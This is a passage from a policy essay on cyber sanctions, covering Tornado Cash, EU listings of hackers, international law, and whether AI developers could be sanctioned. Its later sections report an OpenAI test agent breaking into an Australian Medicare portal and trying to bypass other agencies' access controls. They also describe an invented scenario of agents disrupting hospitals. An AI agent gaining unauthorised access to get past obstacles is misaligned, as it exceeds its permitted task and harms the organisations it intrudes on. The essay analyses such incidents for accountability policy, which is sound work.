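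The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools. Some relayers and token holders did earn fees, but through the separate relayer program, which could still be changed. The Treasury had not shown that any foreign citizen or Tornado Cash itself received those fees.

The court's view of the code is persuasive, but its approach is weakened by considering the pools mostly on their own. The designation targeted a whole service that also included a website, relayers and voting token holders. A business's staff may profit from a tool that nobody owns, and a court can miss this if it examines the tool alone. The court left open whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that OFAC could designate, and whether it had an interest in the pools. A federal judge in Florida had accepted the Treasury's position in a similar case in 2023, and the Fifth Circuit's rulings bind federal courts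 only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list on 21 March 2025. The Treasury cited "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision*, but did not concede that the court's decision required the removal. The users still wanted a judgment that would stop OFAC from sanctioning Tornado Cash again. In April the Texas judge permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions, as Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al* reported.

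On the day OFAC delisted the service, it kept one founder, Roman Semenov, under sanctions. It kept him on the list under its North Korea programme but no longer cited the cyber order as a second ground (OFAC, 2025). A Dutch court convicted another founder, Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted the third, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

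### Owners, suppliers and counterparties

The Tornado Cash sanctions worked by changing what people did. Website operators, exchanges and builders stopped helping, and many users stayed away. The designation had no effect on the code itself, which had no bank account to freeze and could not identify banned customers. Sanctions can act on a program's owner, its suppliers and those who deal with it, but a freeze is ineffective if all of them disappear or refuse to cooperate.

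BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that the operators of many decentralised networks keep some control, so the court's reasoning would probably not protect them. Developers have good reasons to keep control, because they can't repair a flaw in code that nobody can change. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation that requires some smart contracts to be upgradeable, which could put them back under OFAC's authority.

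Even the pools depended on thousands of other people's computers to run Ethereum, but these were so widely spread that no government could make all their owners refuse the transactions. A program on an ordinary rented server is much more exposed because the hosting company can turn it off, even if the program is an AI agent that pays its own bills.

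## What a listing communicates, and its standing in international law

Even if a hacker keeps hacking and has no money in Europe to freeze, a government can argue that listing him was worthwhile because it publicly assigned blame. Turner reports in *Are Sanctions Really Changing Nation-State Cyber Behaviour?* that, according to discussion at RUSI's meeting, many member states use EU listings this way. They can object together without any one of them taking the full political risk of accusing a foreign state.

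A press statement also assigns blame, and is much less work. The argument for going further and listing someone has four premises:

1. By listing someone, a government states a rule and makes clear that he broke it.
2. The evidence has survived a legal process.
3. The listing commits allies to the same account of what happened.
4. Listing someone costs the government something, so it is unlikely to be bluffing.

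If all four hold, other governments should find a listing more credible than a statement.

### Stating a rule

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on voluntary norms for cyberspace. For example, governments should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations. When the EU adopted its July 2026 package, the High Representative called on Russia to follow the UN norms (EEAS, *Cyber / Russia*). NATO accused Russia of disregarding them.

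The reasons given for the listings are less clear about which rule was broken. Associated Press' *EU and Britain target Russian intelligence officers over a major cyberspying campaign* (2026) quotes those for Impuls, which refer to an "external threat" to member states and "a significant effect" on a country outside the EU. These are the EU's own legal criteria, so they explain why the Council could list the company but not which international norm anyone broke.

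Espionage makes the rule even harder to state, because European governments spy too. The EU listed three GRU officers for stealing data from Estonian ministries. *Inside the Fourth EU Cyber Sanctions Package* (Soesanto, 2025) places this theft "squarely" within traditional espionage. EU Cyber Direct's *EU Cyber Sanctions and Cyber Norms* supports using sanctions to promote norms but warns that the EU could face accusations of double standards. A rule against sabotaging power plants is credible, but the EU cannot credibly forbid copying a ministry's files unless it explains why this theft was worse than what its own agencies do.

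### Surviving a legal process

An EU listing must satisfy the Council's lawyers and 27 governments, and weak cases do fail. Finland blamed the hacker group APT31 for breaking into its parliament in 2020, but no listing followed. In *After a Year of Silence, Are EU Cyber Sanctions Dead?*, Soesanto (2021) thought that governments either lacked intelligence linking the group to a Chinese agency or to particular people, or would not share it.

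But the EU's response depends on more than evidence. Soesanto also describes Ghostwriter, a hacking campaign against politicians and journalists. The EU took no action when Poland raised it in June 2021, but issued a declaration within nine days when Germany raised it three months later.

Unless the listed party sues, only officials on the accusing side review the evidence. ABC Color's *El Kremlin rechaza por falta de pruebas acusaciones de cibertaques* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that Russia's accusers never present any proof. He would probably have said so whatever the EU published, but a government in Africa or Asia trying to judge the accusation for itself can't learn much from the three published sentences about Z-Pentest.

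### Committing allies

Every member state must agree to a listing, but most have not always wanted to defend one in public. *Europe Has No Strategy on Cyber Sanctions* (Soesanto 2020) found that of the six states that publicly supported the Bundestag listings, only the Netherlands published a written statement, while the others posted tweets. Germany, whose parliament had been hacked, ignored the announcement. Three days earlier, seven member states had publicly supported an American and British accusation against the GRU's Unit 74455, one more than supported the EU's own sanctions.

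Governments were more vocal about the joint package of July 2026, but NATO members said only that they "take note" of the sanctions themselves.

Countries outside the EU can also align with a Council decision by promising to make their national policies conform to it. Eight countries did so after the Council renewed the cyber listings in May 2026, according to The Brussels Times (2026): Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iceland, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway and Ukraine. Ukrinform's *Ukraine and several third countries join renewed EU sanctions against Russia* (2026) reported that the same eight and Liechtenstein had aligned with the March listings of Chinese and Iranian companies.

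Eight countries outside the EU also apply the freeze. This extends it to more banks, but it is weak evidence that those countries found the accusations convincing. Six are candidates for EU membership, and the EU expects candidates to follow its foreign policy. The other two, Iceland and Norway, are closely tied to the EU through its single market. None of the eight had to publish an assessment of the evidence.

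Candidates don't align automatically, though. Serbia, another candidate, was missing from both cyber statements. Global Sanctions' *EU statements on 3rd country alignment with EU measures* (2026) shows that in July Serbia aligned with EU measures on Sudan and Lebanon, but not with three sets of listings announced at the same time, two of which concerned Russia. A candidate's decision to join therefore reveals something about its politics, though not about the quality of the evidence.

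A British listing is a better test because Britain applies its own legal criteria. Britain sanctioned Integrity Technology Group and Anxun in December 2025, three months before the EU did, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China calls latest EU cyber sanctions ‘unlawful’* (2026). The two decisions may still rest on the same intelligence, so they can't be counted as two independent investigations.

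### Paying a price

A signal is more credible when it harms the government sending it, because a government that didn't mean it would be unwilling to accept the harm. Listing someone can expose intelligence sources, provoke retaliation and lose European companies a customer. But the harm varies a lot. The EU had already frozen Igor Kostyukov's assets and banned him from travelling in January 2019, over the poisoning of Sergei Skripal. Listing him again for the Bundestag hack did the EU almost no further harm, beyond the loss of whatever intelligence the case revealed.

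Soesanto thought that listing Dmitry Badin might even be counterproductive. Germany had a warrant for his arrest, and a travel ban makes him less likely to enter the EU, where police could arrest him. This is a fair criticism of the design, though Badin was unlikely to visit anyway.

Listing a Chinese company carries a greater risk of retaliation. In July 2026 China banned supplies of goods with both civilian and military uses to 14 European organisations, including the arms maker Rheinmetall, according to OSW's *China hits Europe’s defence industry in response to the EU’s 21st sanctions* (2026). China was responding to EU sanctions over Russia's war, not to cyber listings, but ministers who list a Chinese company have to consider that it could do the same again. If accepting that risk makes a signal stronger, listing two Chinese companies in March sent a stronger signal than listing another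 GRU officer would have.

### Rare, late and symbolic

Stefan Soesanto, a security researcher, has criticised EU cyber sanctions since 2018, before they existed. *A hammer in search of a nail* (Soesanto, 2018) predicted that a system requiring unanimity would be dysfunctional from the start. In 2020 he called the listings "largely symbolic" and asked whether the framework had already run its course. In 2021 he pointed out that the United States had imposed cyber-related sanctions on 99 people and 59 organisations since April 2015, while the EU's list still had only 12 entries. If governments announce a powerful new tool and hardly use it, adversaries may conclude that those governments lack the will to use it.

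The bleakest of these predictions proved wrong. Listings are no longer so rare, as the EU added 18 of its 39 entries in 2026 alone. They are often still late, but Soesanto himself came to think that the EU was not always to blame. Estonia waited until 5 September 2024 to publicly accuse the three GRU officers, and the EU listed them less than five months later. Most of the four-year delay came earlier, while Estonia and its partners worked on the case, partly through Operation Toy Soldier, which involved 14 services from ten countries.

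The EU has been listing targets faster, but it still hasn't shown that its listings froze anything substantial, so the complaint about empty accounts applies. One busy year also doesn't show that the EU will keep up this pace.

Soesanto also argued that each new listing of the GRU weakens the EU's claim that sanctions change behaviour. This is a good objection to using sanctions for coercion, but a weaker one if their purpose is to assign blame, since courts keep convicting burglars even though burglary continues. Still, a government that keeps making the same accusation without doing anything more may eventually look resigned to the attacks.

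### Naming hackers through criminal charges

Research on criminal charges offers some evidence on whether public blame deters anyone. Nguyen (2022), in *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, studied what she calls "bare" indictments, which American prosecutors bring against hackers in countries without an extradition treaty with the United States. The accused will probably never stand trial, so any deterrence must come mainly from other consequences, such as being publicly labelled a criminal.

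Nguyen drew on criminology, where "informal sanctions" means penalties such as shame and lost reputation. She expected their effect to depend on what a hacker wanted:

- Status-seeking hackers want prestige for themselves or their country, and a public criminal charge takes away some of it.
- Thrill-seeking hackers may decide that the trouble outweighs the excitement.
- Profit-seeking hackers can keep making money whatever people call them.

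To test this, she built a dataset of indictments under the main American hacking law and compared cases from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. She inferred each hacker's motive from their behaviour, then looked at what happened after the charges. The cases mostly fitted her theory. Chinese hacking declined around the time of the May 2014 charges against Chinese officers, while Lazarus, which she classed as profit-seeking, kept stealing.

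She also reported that charges did not stop Russian state disinformation campaigns. In July 2021 prosecutors charged members of the Chinese group APT40 as a large coalition of governments condemned China's hacking, but she found that this didn't deter the hackers either. The APT40 case is evidence against the view that blame works if enough allies repeat it.

Nguyen acknowledges that nobody has rigorously proved that indictments deter hackers. Motives make this especially hard to prove, because most hackers have several and nobody can observe them directly. She classed the Iranians behind the SamSam ransomware as thrill-seekers, and their attacks stopped after prosecutors charged two men in November 2018. But prosecutors said the pair had collected over $6 million in ransoms, which makes profit at least as plausible a motive. OFAC also sanctioned two alleged money changers on the day prosecutors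 announced the charges, so the case doesn't show what effect naming the two men had on its own.

She also interprets Chinese hackers' shift from seeking prestige to seeking profit as evidence of deterrence. If stopping and changing motive both count as success, the theory is hard to disprove. A better test would compare hackers whom prosecutors named with similar hackers they had identified but not named.

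If Nguyen is right, a listing might also deter hackers who care about their reputation abroad, since it names them too. It would do little to deter an officer whose superiors reward him for being named. She also argues that imposing sanctions too early can weaken the effect of charges, because the accused then have nothing more to fear.

### Retorsion and countermeasures

No treaty covers cyber sanctions, so their legality depends on general rules of international law. A government may do something unfriendly to another country as long as it breaks no obligation, even if the other country hasn't broken the law first. Lawyers call this retorsion, and expelling a diplomat is a standard example. Poli and Sommario (2023) describe the EU's cyber sanctions as "unfriendly measures", which fits this category.

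A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that the law excuses because the target state broke international law first. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions* traces the conditions to articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A countermeasure must be proportionate, and it must aim to make the responsible state meet its obligations, not to punish it. The state taking it must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, and must stop once the other state complies. A government that says it only wants to assign blame would therefore have trouble defending its sanctions as countermeasures.

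Whether a cyber sanction needs this defence depends on the measure and the target.

| Measure | Usual position | What could make it unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Travel ban on a hacker | Retorsion | A duty to admit officials to meetings of international organisations |
| Ban on future payments and dealings | Retorsion | A trade agreement with no applicable security exception |
| Freeze on a private person's or company's assets | Often retorsion | An investment treaty or human rights law |
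| Freeze on a military unit's assets | Disputed | State immunity |

State immunity protects much government property from foreign courts. Lawyers disagree about whether it also protects that property when ministers freeze it without a court case. If it does, the EU would need to defend its asset freeze on Unit 74455 as a countermeasure, which would require showing that Russia had broken international law. The EU avoids making that claim by saying that a listing doesn't attribute an attack to a state. Nobody has had to settle the question, probably because the unit has no known bank account in Europe.

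It may also be hard to prove that a state broke the law. Cutting off another country's electricity is a strong case, but international law has no general ban on spying. Governments disagree about whether breaking into a foreign network violates sovereignty. France says it can, while Britain doesn't recognise a separate rule of sovereignty that would make it illegal. If a criminal gang carried out the attack, the EU would have to show that a state directed the gang or failed in a legal duty to stop it.

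Even then, it is unclear whether countries that were not attacked may take countermeasures too. Estonia argued in 2019 that they may, and France rejected the idea the same year. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions* cites the legal scholar Marco Gestri, who called the EU "a trailblazer" in such collective countermeasures. Retorsion is the safer defence for most cyber listings.

### Legality and normative value

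*Unilateral Cyber Sanctions* (Bogdanova and Vásquez Callo-Müller, 2021) argues that governments turned to sanctions because no binding international rules deal specifically with malicious conduct in cyberspace. *Unilateral Cyber Sanctions and Global Cybersecurity Law-Making* (Vásquez Callo-Müller and Bogdanova, 2022) calls sanctions an overlooked way of "defining and flagging" such conduct. If enough governments imposed sanctions for attacks on hospitals, for example, it would become harder to claim that such attacks were acceptable.

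But Bogdanova and Vásquez Callo-Müller see two dangers in leaving the legal status of sanctions undefined. Powerful countries could use sanctions ruthlessly and do serious economic harm, and doubts about their legality could weaken both the signal they send and any deterrence. The two writers add that companies might challenge sanctions before investment tribunals.

Their second worry seems right, and relying on retorsion, the safest legal defence, makes the problem worse. A government that relies on retorsion doesn't have to say that the hacker's state broke the law, so the listing contributes little to agreement on what the law forbids. To make a stronger statement, the government would have to name the state and the obligation it broke, and others could dispute both. The EU could do this in a separate statement without changing the legal basis of the freeze. Its statement of July 2026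 did not name a specific legal obligation that Russia had broken.

### Objections from China and Russia

China called the EU's March 2026 listings "illicit unilateral sanctions", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes EU's illicit unilateral sanctions against Chinese entities* (2026). Two years earlier, it had called American and British sanctions "groundless" and made formal protests (Export Compliance Daily's *China Criticizes US, UK Sanctions for Cyberattacks*, 2024).

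Unilateral sanctions are those imposed without approval from the UN Security Council. The UN General Assembly has strongly rejected them, and a UN special rapporteur, Idriss Jazairy, asked whether its opposition pointed to a new legal ban. Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Unilateral Sanctions in International Law* (2023) reports that most legal scholars think it does not. A customary ban would require governments to generally refrain from such sanctions because they believed them illegal, and many governments still impose them. Each sanction therefore has to be judged against the specific rules that apply to it.

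China and Russia's general objection to sanctions without UN approval is hard to accept, because both impose such sanctions themselves. Both can also veto Security Council resolutions, so requiring the Council's approval would let them protect their own hackers. Their complaint about missing evidence is stronger, because the EU could publish more evidence and often chooses not to.

Russia responded to the July 2026 package with denials and threats. Its ambassador in Berlin said more "illegal sanctions" would have consequences (Teslova, 2026, *Russia rejects EU cyberattack allegations as 'groundless'*). The foreign ministry promised to answer Britain's sanctions, the state broadcaster reported (Миронов, 2026, *В Кремле отреагировали на обвинения Европы о якобы причастности РФ к кибератакам*). Russian diplomats in Brussels accused the EU of avoiding cooperation and pointed to Russia's role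 in starting work on the 2024 UN cybercrime convention (TASS, 2026, *Russian permanent mission accuses EU of making unfounded public accusations against Moscow*). Peskov said Russia had learned to get around sanctions.

Neither country appears to have imposed counter-sanctions specifically over the EU's 2026 cyber listings. In April, Russia banned more European officials, activists and academics from entering, but mainly in response to sanctions over Ukraine and to military support for Kyiv. It didn't publish their names or number, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia MFA Expands Entry Ban List in Response to New EU Sanctions* (2026). Someone on the list might therefore learn of the ban only when trying to enter Russia.

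## Could an AI developer be sanctioned for what its agents do?

In June 2026 an unreleased AI model broke into an Australian government website while OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing it. The model was working as an agent, so it could take many steps online without a person approving each one. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company had asked it to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

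OpenAI has admitted the intrusion but says that it never wanted it to happen.

### The Medicare breach

At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency Services Australia runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents released to parliament, reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

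The known harm was small. The agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. OpenAI also reported activity at three other public bodies. At the Institute, the agents tried and failed to bypass access controls, and everything they downloaded appears to have been public. At Victoria's health department, it is unclear whether outsiders should have been able to see the data.

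OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because its agents committed a worse one in July, against the AI company Hugging Face. That attack led OpenAI to search the records of billions of earlier test and training runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later. It emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the following afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

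The email was also unreliable. In it, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but later that month the company publicly listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or used the word "credentials" differently. Either way, an official who relied on the email would have underestimated the breach.

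In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for access that its models "were not authorised to" have, and for how it handled the response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and that the company conceded it had botched the matter.

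### Australia's response

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies. He didn't release the review, apparently for national security reasons, so outsiders can't check its findings. Some of the recommendations concern the government's own failings, such as leaving systems connected to the internet unnecessarily.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the three recommendations that matter most for AI companies. The first two are that the government consider making these companies report incidents by a deadline, and explore ways to protect those who report. The third is that it consider a new criminal offence for a company whose model does harm, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". This recommendation is only for officials to explore the offence, though some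 news reports described it as already agreed.

The government also plans a new AI safety regulator, with legislation due in 2027. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or don't report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In October, Parliament's committee on AI similarly called for independent experts to work inside the leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

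The Australian Federal Police told parliament they had not opened an investigation into the breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article states that the agent broke no current law, but no police investigation has tested that claim. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because the agent broke no current law.

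Nobody appears to have proposed sanctions against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is in charge of OFAC, blamed the company's managers and wanted legal consequences for companies whose agents break out. He seems to have had penalties other than sanctions in mind, as The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026) doesn't report that he mentioned them.

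### The Medicare breach under three sanctions laws

Sanctions could still be legally possible. No government or court appears to have applied a cyber sanctions law to an AI developer, so the legal interpretations below are untested.

Unauthorised access is the easiest element to prove because OpenAI has admitted it, and access alone meets the EU's definition of a cyber-attack. The admission is less useful for the other three sites, since downloading public statistics is not a cyber-attack. The failed attempts at the Institute might count as attempted attacks, but only if success would have had a significant effect.

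Australia's sanctions cover conduct anywhere in the world, so an attack's foreign origin is no obstacle. It would be little obstacle for the EU either. If the agent had entered a Dutch portal, the attack would count as coming from outside the EU because OpenAI operates from the United States. For an attack on Australia itself, EU ministers would have to decide that a response served the EU's foreign-policy aims. The American order could not be used, because it requires the attack to come largely from abroad and the sanctioned party to be foreign, and neither condition is met here.

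The breach would most likely not count as significant under either the EU's or Australia's rules. As far as anyone knows, it didn't interrupt any service or expose anyone's personal details, and the government has not reported a large loss. A supporter of a listing could point out that the agent retrieved credentials, which a thief might have used to go further. But this agent was looking for spending figures, and there is no sign that it was about to do anything more damaging. The Australian foreign minister would also struggle to call the incident significant after the prime minister called its effects minor.

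Intent is a harder question, because OpenAI says the intrusion was unintentional and the Australian government hasn't claimed otherwise. Australia's cyber agency made a similar distinction in its annual report, which covers criminals and foreign spies but also mentions threats from "the unintended actions of AI agents", according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. An accident could probably qualify under EU or Australian law, but OpenAI could cite its lack of malice as a defence. The American test is the least demanding, because the activity only has to "involve" compromising a computer.

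One could argue that the agent had a purpose, since it looked for a way past an obstacle. Dana McKay, a computing researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, called the word "misaligned" disingenuous because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. She has a point about foreseeability, since a company that trains a model to persist should expect it to sometimes persist where it shouldn't. But that supports calling OpenAI careless, not attributing the agent's purpose to the company.

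Responsibility then depends on what OpenAI did and failed to do. It built the model, gave it the task and connected it to the internet. In an ordinary sense, it therefore caused the breach, which may be enough under the Australian law. A lawyer for the EU could also cite the clause on facilitating an attack by omission. The agent had tried to get past another agency's controls before it reached the Medicare portal, and somebody watching could have stopped it, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed for almost two months.

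But sanctioning a company for an omission usually requires that it had some warning, and the best-known warning, the attack on Hugging Face in July, came after the Medicare breach. OpenAI would have a much weaker excuse if the same thing happened in 2027. The slow notification doesn't qualify as such an omission either, because a company can't facilitate an intrusion that ended two months earlier.

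### A larger outbreak

Suppose an American developer tests a new model, and its agents spend six days breaking into 420 organisations in nine countries. Nobody at the company ordered this. The agents disable the appointment systems of 35 hospitals in Germany, France and Spain, forcing the hospitals to postpone 9,000 appointments. Losses come to €210 million in the EU and A$95 million in Australia.

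An automatic alarm reports suspicious traffic to the developer on the second day. Managers suspect a false alarm and don't want to lose the test results, so they let the agents run until the sixth day. About €150 million of the European losses occur after the alarm. The table compares this invented case with the Medicare breach.

| Element | Medicare breach | Invented outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Yes, at the Medicare portal | Yes |
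| Foreign origin | Enough for the EU and Australia, but not the US | The same |
| Significant effect | Probably not | Clearly yes |
| Intent to cause harm | None known | None, though managers ignored a risk |
| Responsibility | Caused by the company's agent, with no known warning | Much stronger after the alarm |

The losses show only that the harm was significant. Without the alarm, the developer could still argue that it had neither wanted the harm nor known about it, however large the losses. Because the alarm sounded, the Council's statement of reasons can cite a decision that particular people made on a known date and that was followed by €150 million of losses. The managers were not hostile, but they knew enough to investigate and had the power to stop the agents.

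Proving this would be difficult without the company's help, because the evidence of the alarm is in the developer's records. The published facts might show only that 420 organisations suffered intrusions from the same source. An EU court would also ask whether the managers understood the alarm. A company that gets 500 false alarms a week has a better excuse for misreading a real one than a company that gets two a year.

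The Treasury couldn't designate the developer under the American order even if the victims included American hospitals, because the developer is American. If it were Canadian and ran the test from Toronto, the Treasury probably could, because the attack would come from abroad, threaten American interests and disrupt computers. The Treasury wouldn't have to prove that the company knew anything, although officials would surely prefer to ask the Canadian government to deal with it first.

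If an American developer's foreign subsidiary ran the test itself, the Treasury might also be able to designate the subsidiary, but this wouldn't freeze the parent company's assets.

### What the developer's own government could do

The limit to foreign persons matters less than it seems, because a government has better ways to control a company in its own territory. American prosecutors can charge an American company under the hacking laws, though they would face the difficulty of proving intent. Victims can also sue the company. Freezing a domestic company's assets would make sense only if the government wanted to shut down the whole business.

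The US government can also restrict a developer's business without designating it. In 2026 it used a directive to restrict access to Anthropic's models. Restricting access can be narrower than a freeze, because the company can keep paying its staff and maintaining its safety systems while some customers lose a product. But some of those customers may be innocent foreigners. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), Australia's parliamentary committee heard evidence that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions can affect access to AI, even when they come from close allies.

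After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed a more direct power. Under their AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could intervene when a model takes a risky action that its developer didn't intend, and officials could order the company to shut the model down, according to The Straits Times' *White House monitors OpenAI’s ‘rogue’ AI incident*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026) describes daily fines, a 15-day reporting deadline and a damage threshold of $100 million.

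A shutdown order would be far more useful than a sanction in the first days of an outbreak, because it would require the developer to do the one thing that victims need, and an asset freeze would not. But the power would belong to the United States, so a foreign government whose hospitals were under attack could only ask Washington to use it. The invented outbreak would pass the $100 million threshold if officials counted foreign losses, but might not if they counted only American ones.

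Senator Bernie Sanders has a harsher proposal. He wants to ban AI superintelligence, with a "corporate death penalty" for organisations that break the ban and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Such penalties would probably frighten an American company more than any sanctions list, but Sanders's plan is much less likely to become law.

### What a foreign listing would stop

A foreign government can put an American developer on its sanctions list without Washington's permission. If the EU did so after the invented outbreak, banks in the EU would have to freeze the company's accounts on the same day. The freeze also covers economic resources, so the company could not earn money from servers it owned in Ireland, or sell its European offices or its shares in European companies.

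The making-available ban would do more damage. A Spanish hospital that uses the developer's model to sort X-ray referrals could no longer pay its monthly bill. Paying through an American cloud company might also break the ban if part of the money went to the developer. European data centres couldn't rent the developer more computers, and investors in the EU couldn't buy new shares in it.

The EU's rules don't forbid a hospital from receiving something free from a listed company. They also let customers pay what they owe under older contracts into the company's frozen accounts. So the developer could in principle keep the model online for existing customers, but few companies would keep providing an expensive service without access to the payments. The developer would probably stop serving Europe, and the 35 hospitals that had just recovered from its agents might lose its software too.

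Governments could reduce this harm with exceptions, as OFAC did when it let customers keep dealing with a Cambodian water company. A listing of a large AI developer would need permission for at least these dealings:

- Hospitals, banks and emergency services go on paying for the model until they can replace it.
- Victims and security companies work with the developer to find and stop its remaining agents.
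- Suppliers keep providing the computers and services that the developer needs for monitoring and security fixes.
- The developer pays its European staff, taxes and lawyers.
- Courts or national authorities release frozen money to compensate victims.

OFAC could publish such permissions as general licences. The EU's case-by-case releases don't suit a hospital's software subscription well, so the Council would probably have to write an exception into its rules before listing the company. In Australia, paying a listed company without permission is a crime, so hospitals would want permission before their next bill fell due.

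With these exceptions, the sanction would mainly affect new customers, new investment and the company's reputation. This could still be expensive for a company that constantly needs to raise money. But the measure would be much weaker than its announcement suggested, and banks might refuse even permitted payments.

Dependence also limits what a government can credibly threaten. Albanese wants AI companies to build data centres in Australia, partly to keep advanced AI available if a conflict cuts off foreign suppliers. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* says that even the threat of imprisoning executives could discourage such investment, and sanctions surely would. A developer that supplies half a country's hospitals has little reason to fear being cut off from them, unless the hospitals can quickly switch to a competitor. Piper Alderman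 advises Australian businesses to find out whether they could switch if access changed, which is good advice for governments too.

### The case for listing a developer

Unlike GRU officers, AI companies have a lot to lose abroad. Their managers decide how much to spend on safety and answer to investors who would hate to see the company on a sanctions list. If sanctions deter anyone, they should deter these managers.

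Ordinary fines may not deter AI companies. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argued that these companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". A fine of A$50 million is less than 0.005 percent of the value of a company worth US$1 trillion, which could treat it as an ordinary expense. Losing the European market would be harder to ignore. However, Walsh wanted prosecutions and personal liability for the people in charge, not sanctions.

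Listing can also help foreign victims when the developer's own government does nothing. A hospital in Madrid, for example, has no vote in the United States and may wait years for an American court to rule, but the Spanish government can act at once, without catching anyone or waiting for Congress. Freezing the developer's European assets also stops the company from moving them while the hospital sues.

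But sanctions are a poor remedy by themselves, because the hospital would still have to win its lawsuit to get any of the frozen money. A court could often freeze enough money to cover the claim without banning every customer from paying the company. A government's best reason to list the developer is therefore to change its behaviour or warn others, not to compensate victims.

### Why fines and liability usually fit better

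Governments created cyber sanctions for people whom their police couldn't reach. The Department of Home Affairs' *annual cyber threat report highlights evolving threat* presented Australia's first use of the power as a step to "deter cybercriminals and hold them to account". An AI developer that sends its chief strategy officer to answer questions in parliament is already within the authorities' reach, so it isn't the kind of target these sanctions were created for.

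A regulator can match a fine to the harm and to the company's carelessness. It can fine a company A$2 million for a late report and A$200 million for ignoring an alarm, and either penalty ends once the company pays. Sanctions can't be scaled this way, because a company is either on the list or off it. A single EU government could also keep a company on the list after it had fixed the problem.

Existing criminal law has a different weakness. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), pointed to the Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data. An agent isn't a legal person and can't have intent or knowledge in law, so a prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the person or company behind it. That is very difficult if the agent did something they neither ordered nor foresaw.

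Sanctions would avoid this problem, since ministers don't have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, but that is a bad reason to choose them. The lower standard makes some sense for a hacker who will never come to court. OpenAI would come to court and defend itself, so a government that punished it without a trial would have to explain why a trial was unnecessary.

The proposed "failure to prevent" offence deals with the problem better. A prosecutor would have to prove that the model did harm and that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it, but not that anyone wanted the harm. In the invented outbreak, the ignored alarm would be central to the trial. In the Medicare case, the two sides would argue about whether it was reasonable to give a model with fewer safeguards unmonitored internet access. Walsh thinks OpenAI could simply have disconnected it. That would have prevented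 the breach, but a model can't learn to research live websites without some connection, so a court would have to consider filters and monitoring too.

A fine works only if the regulator has some hold over the company, whereas sanctions don't require one. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, wants Australia to make obeying its rules a condition of operating there, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). That works for a company that wants Australian customers. A developer with no business in Australia could ignore both the rule and the fine. It might also have few assets there to freeze, in which case sanctions would depend on other countries joining in.

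### Why punishment could end disclosure

Services Australia apparently didn't know about the breach until OpenAI reported it, 83 days after it happened. Investigators normally need months to attribute an attack, but in this case OpenAI, the company responsible, identified itself by email. Officials still needed five days to confirm that the weakness in their portal existed. The Standard reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that notifying victims was at their discretion, and that they would welcome a law requiring it.

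OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about its models' behaviour. If each notice could put the company on a sanctions list, its lawyers would want it to send far fewer. They might also advise against searching old test records, since a company can't be accused of hiding something it never found. That would probably be worse than sending fewer notices, because nobody outside the company would know it hadn't searched.

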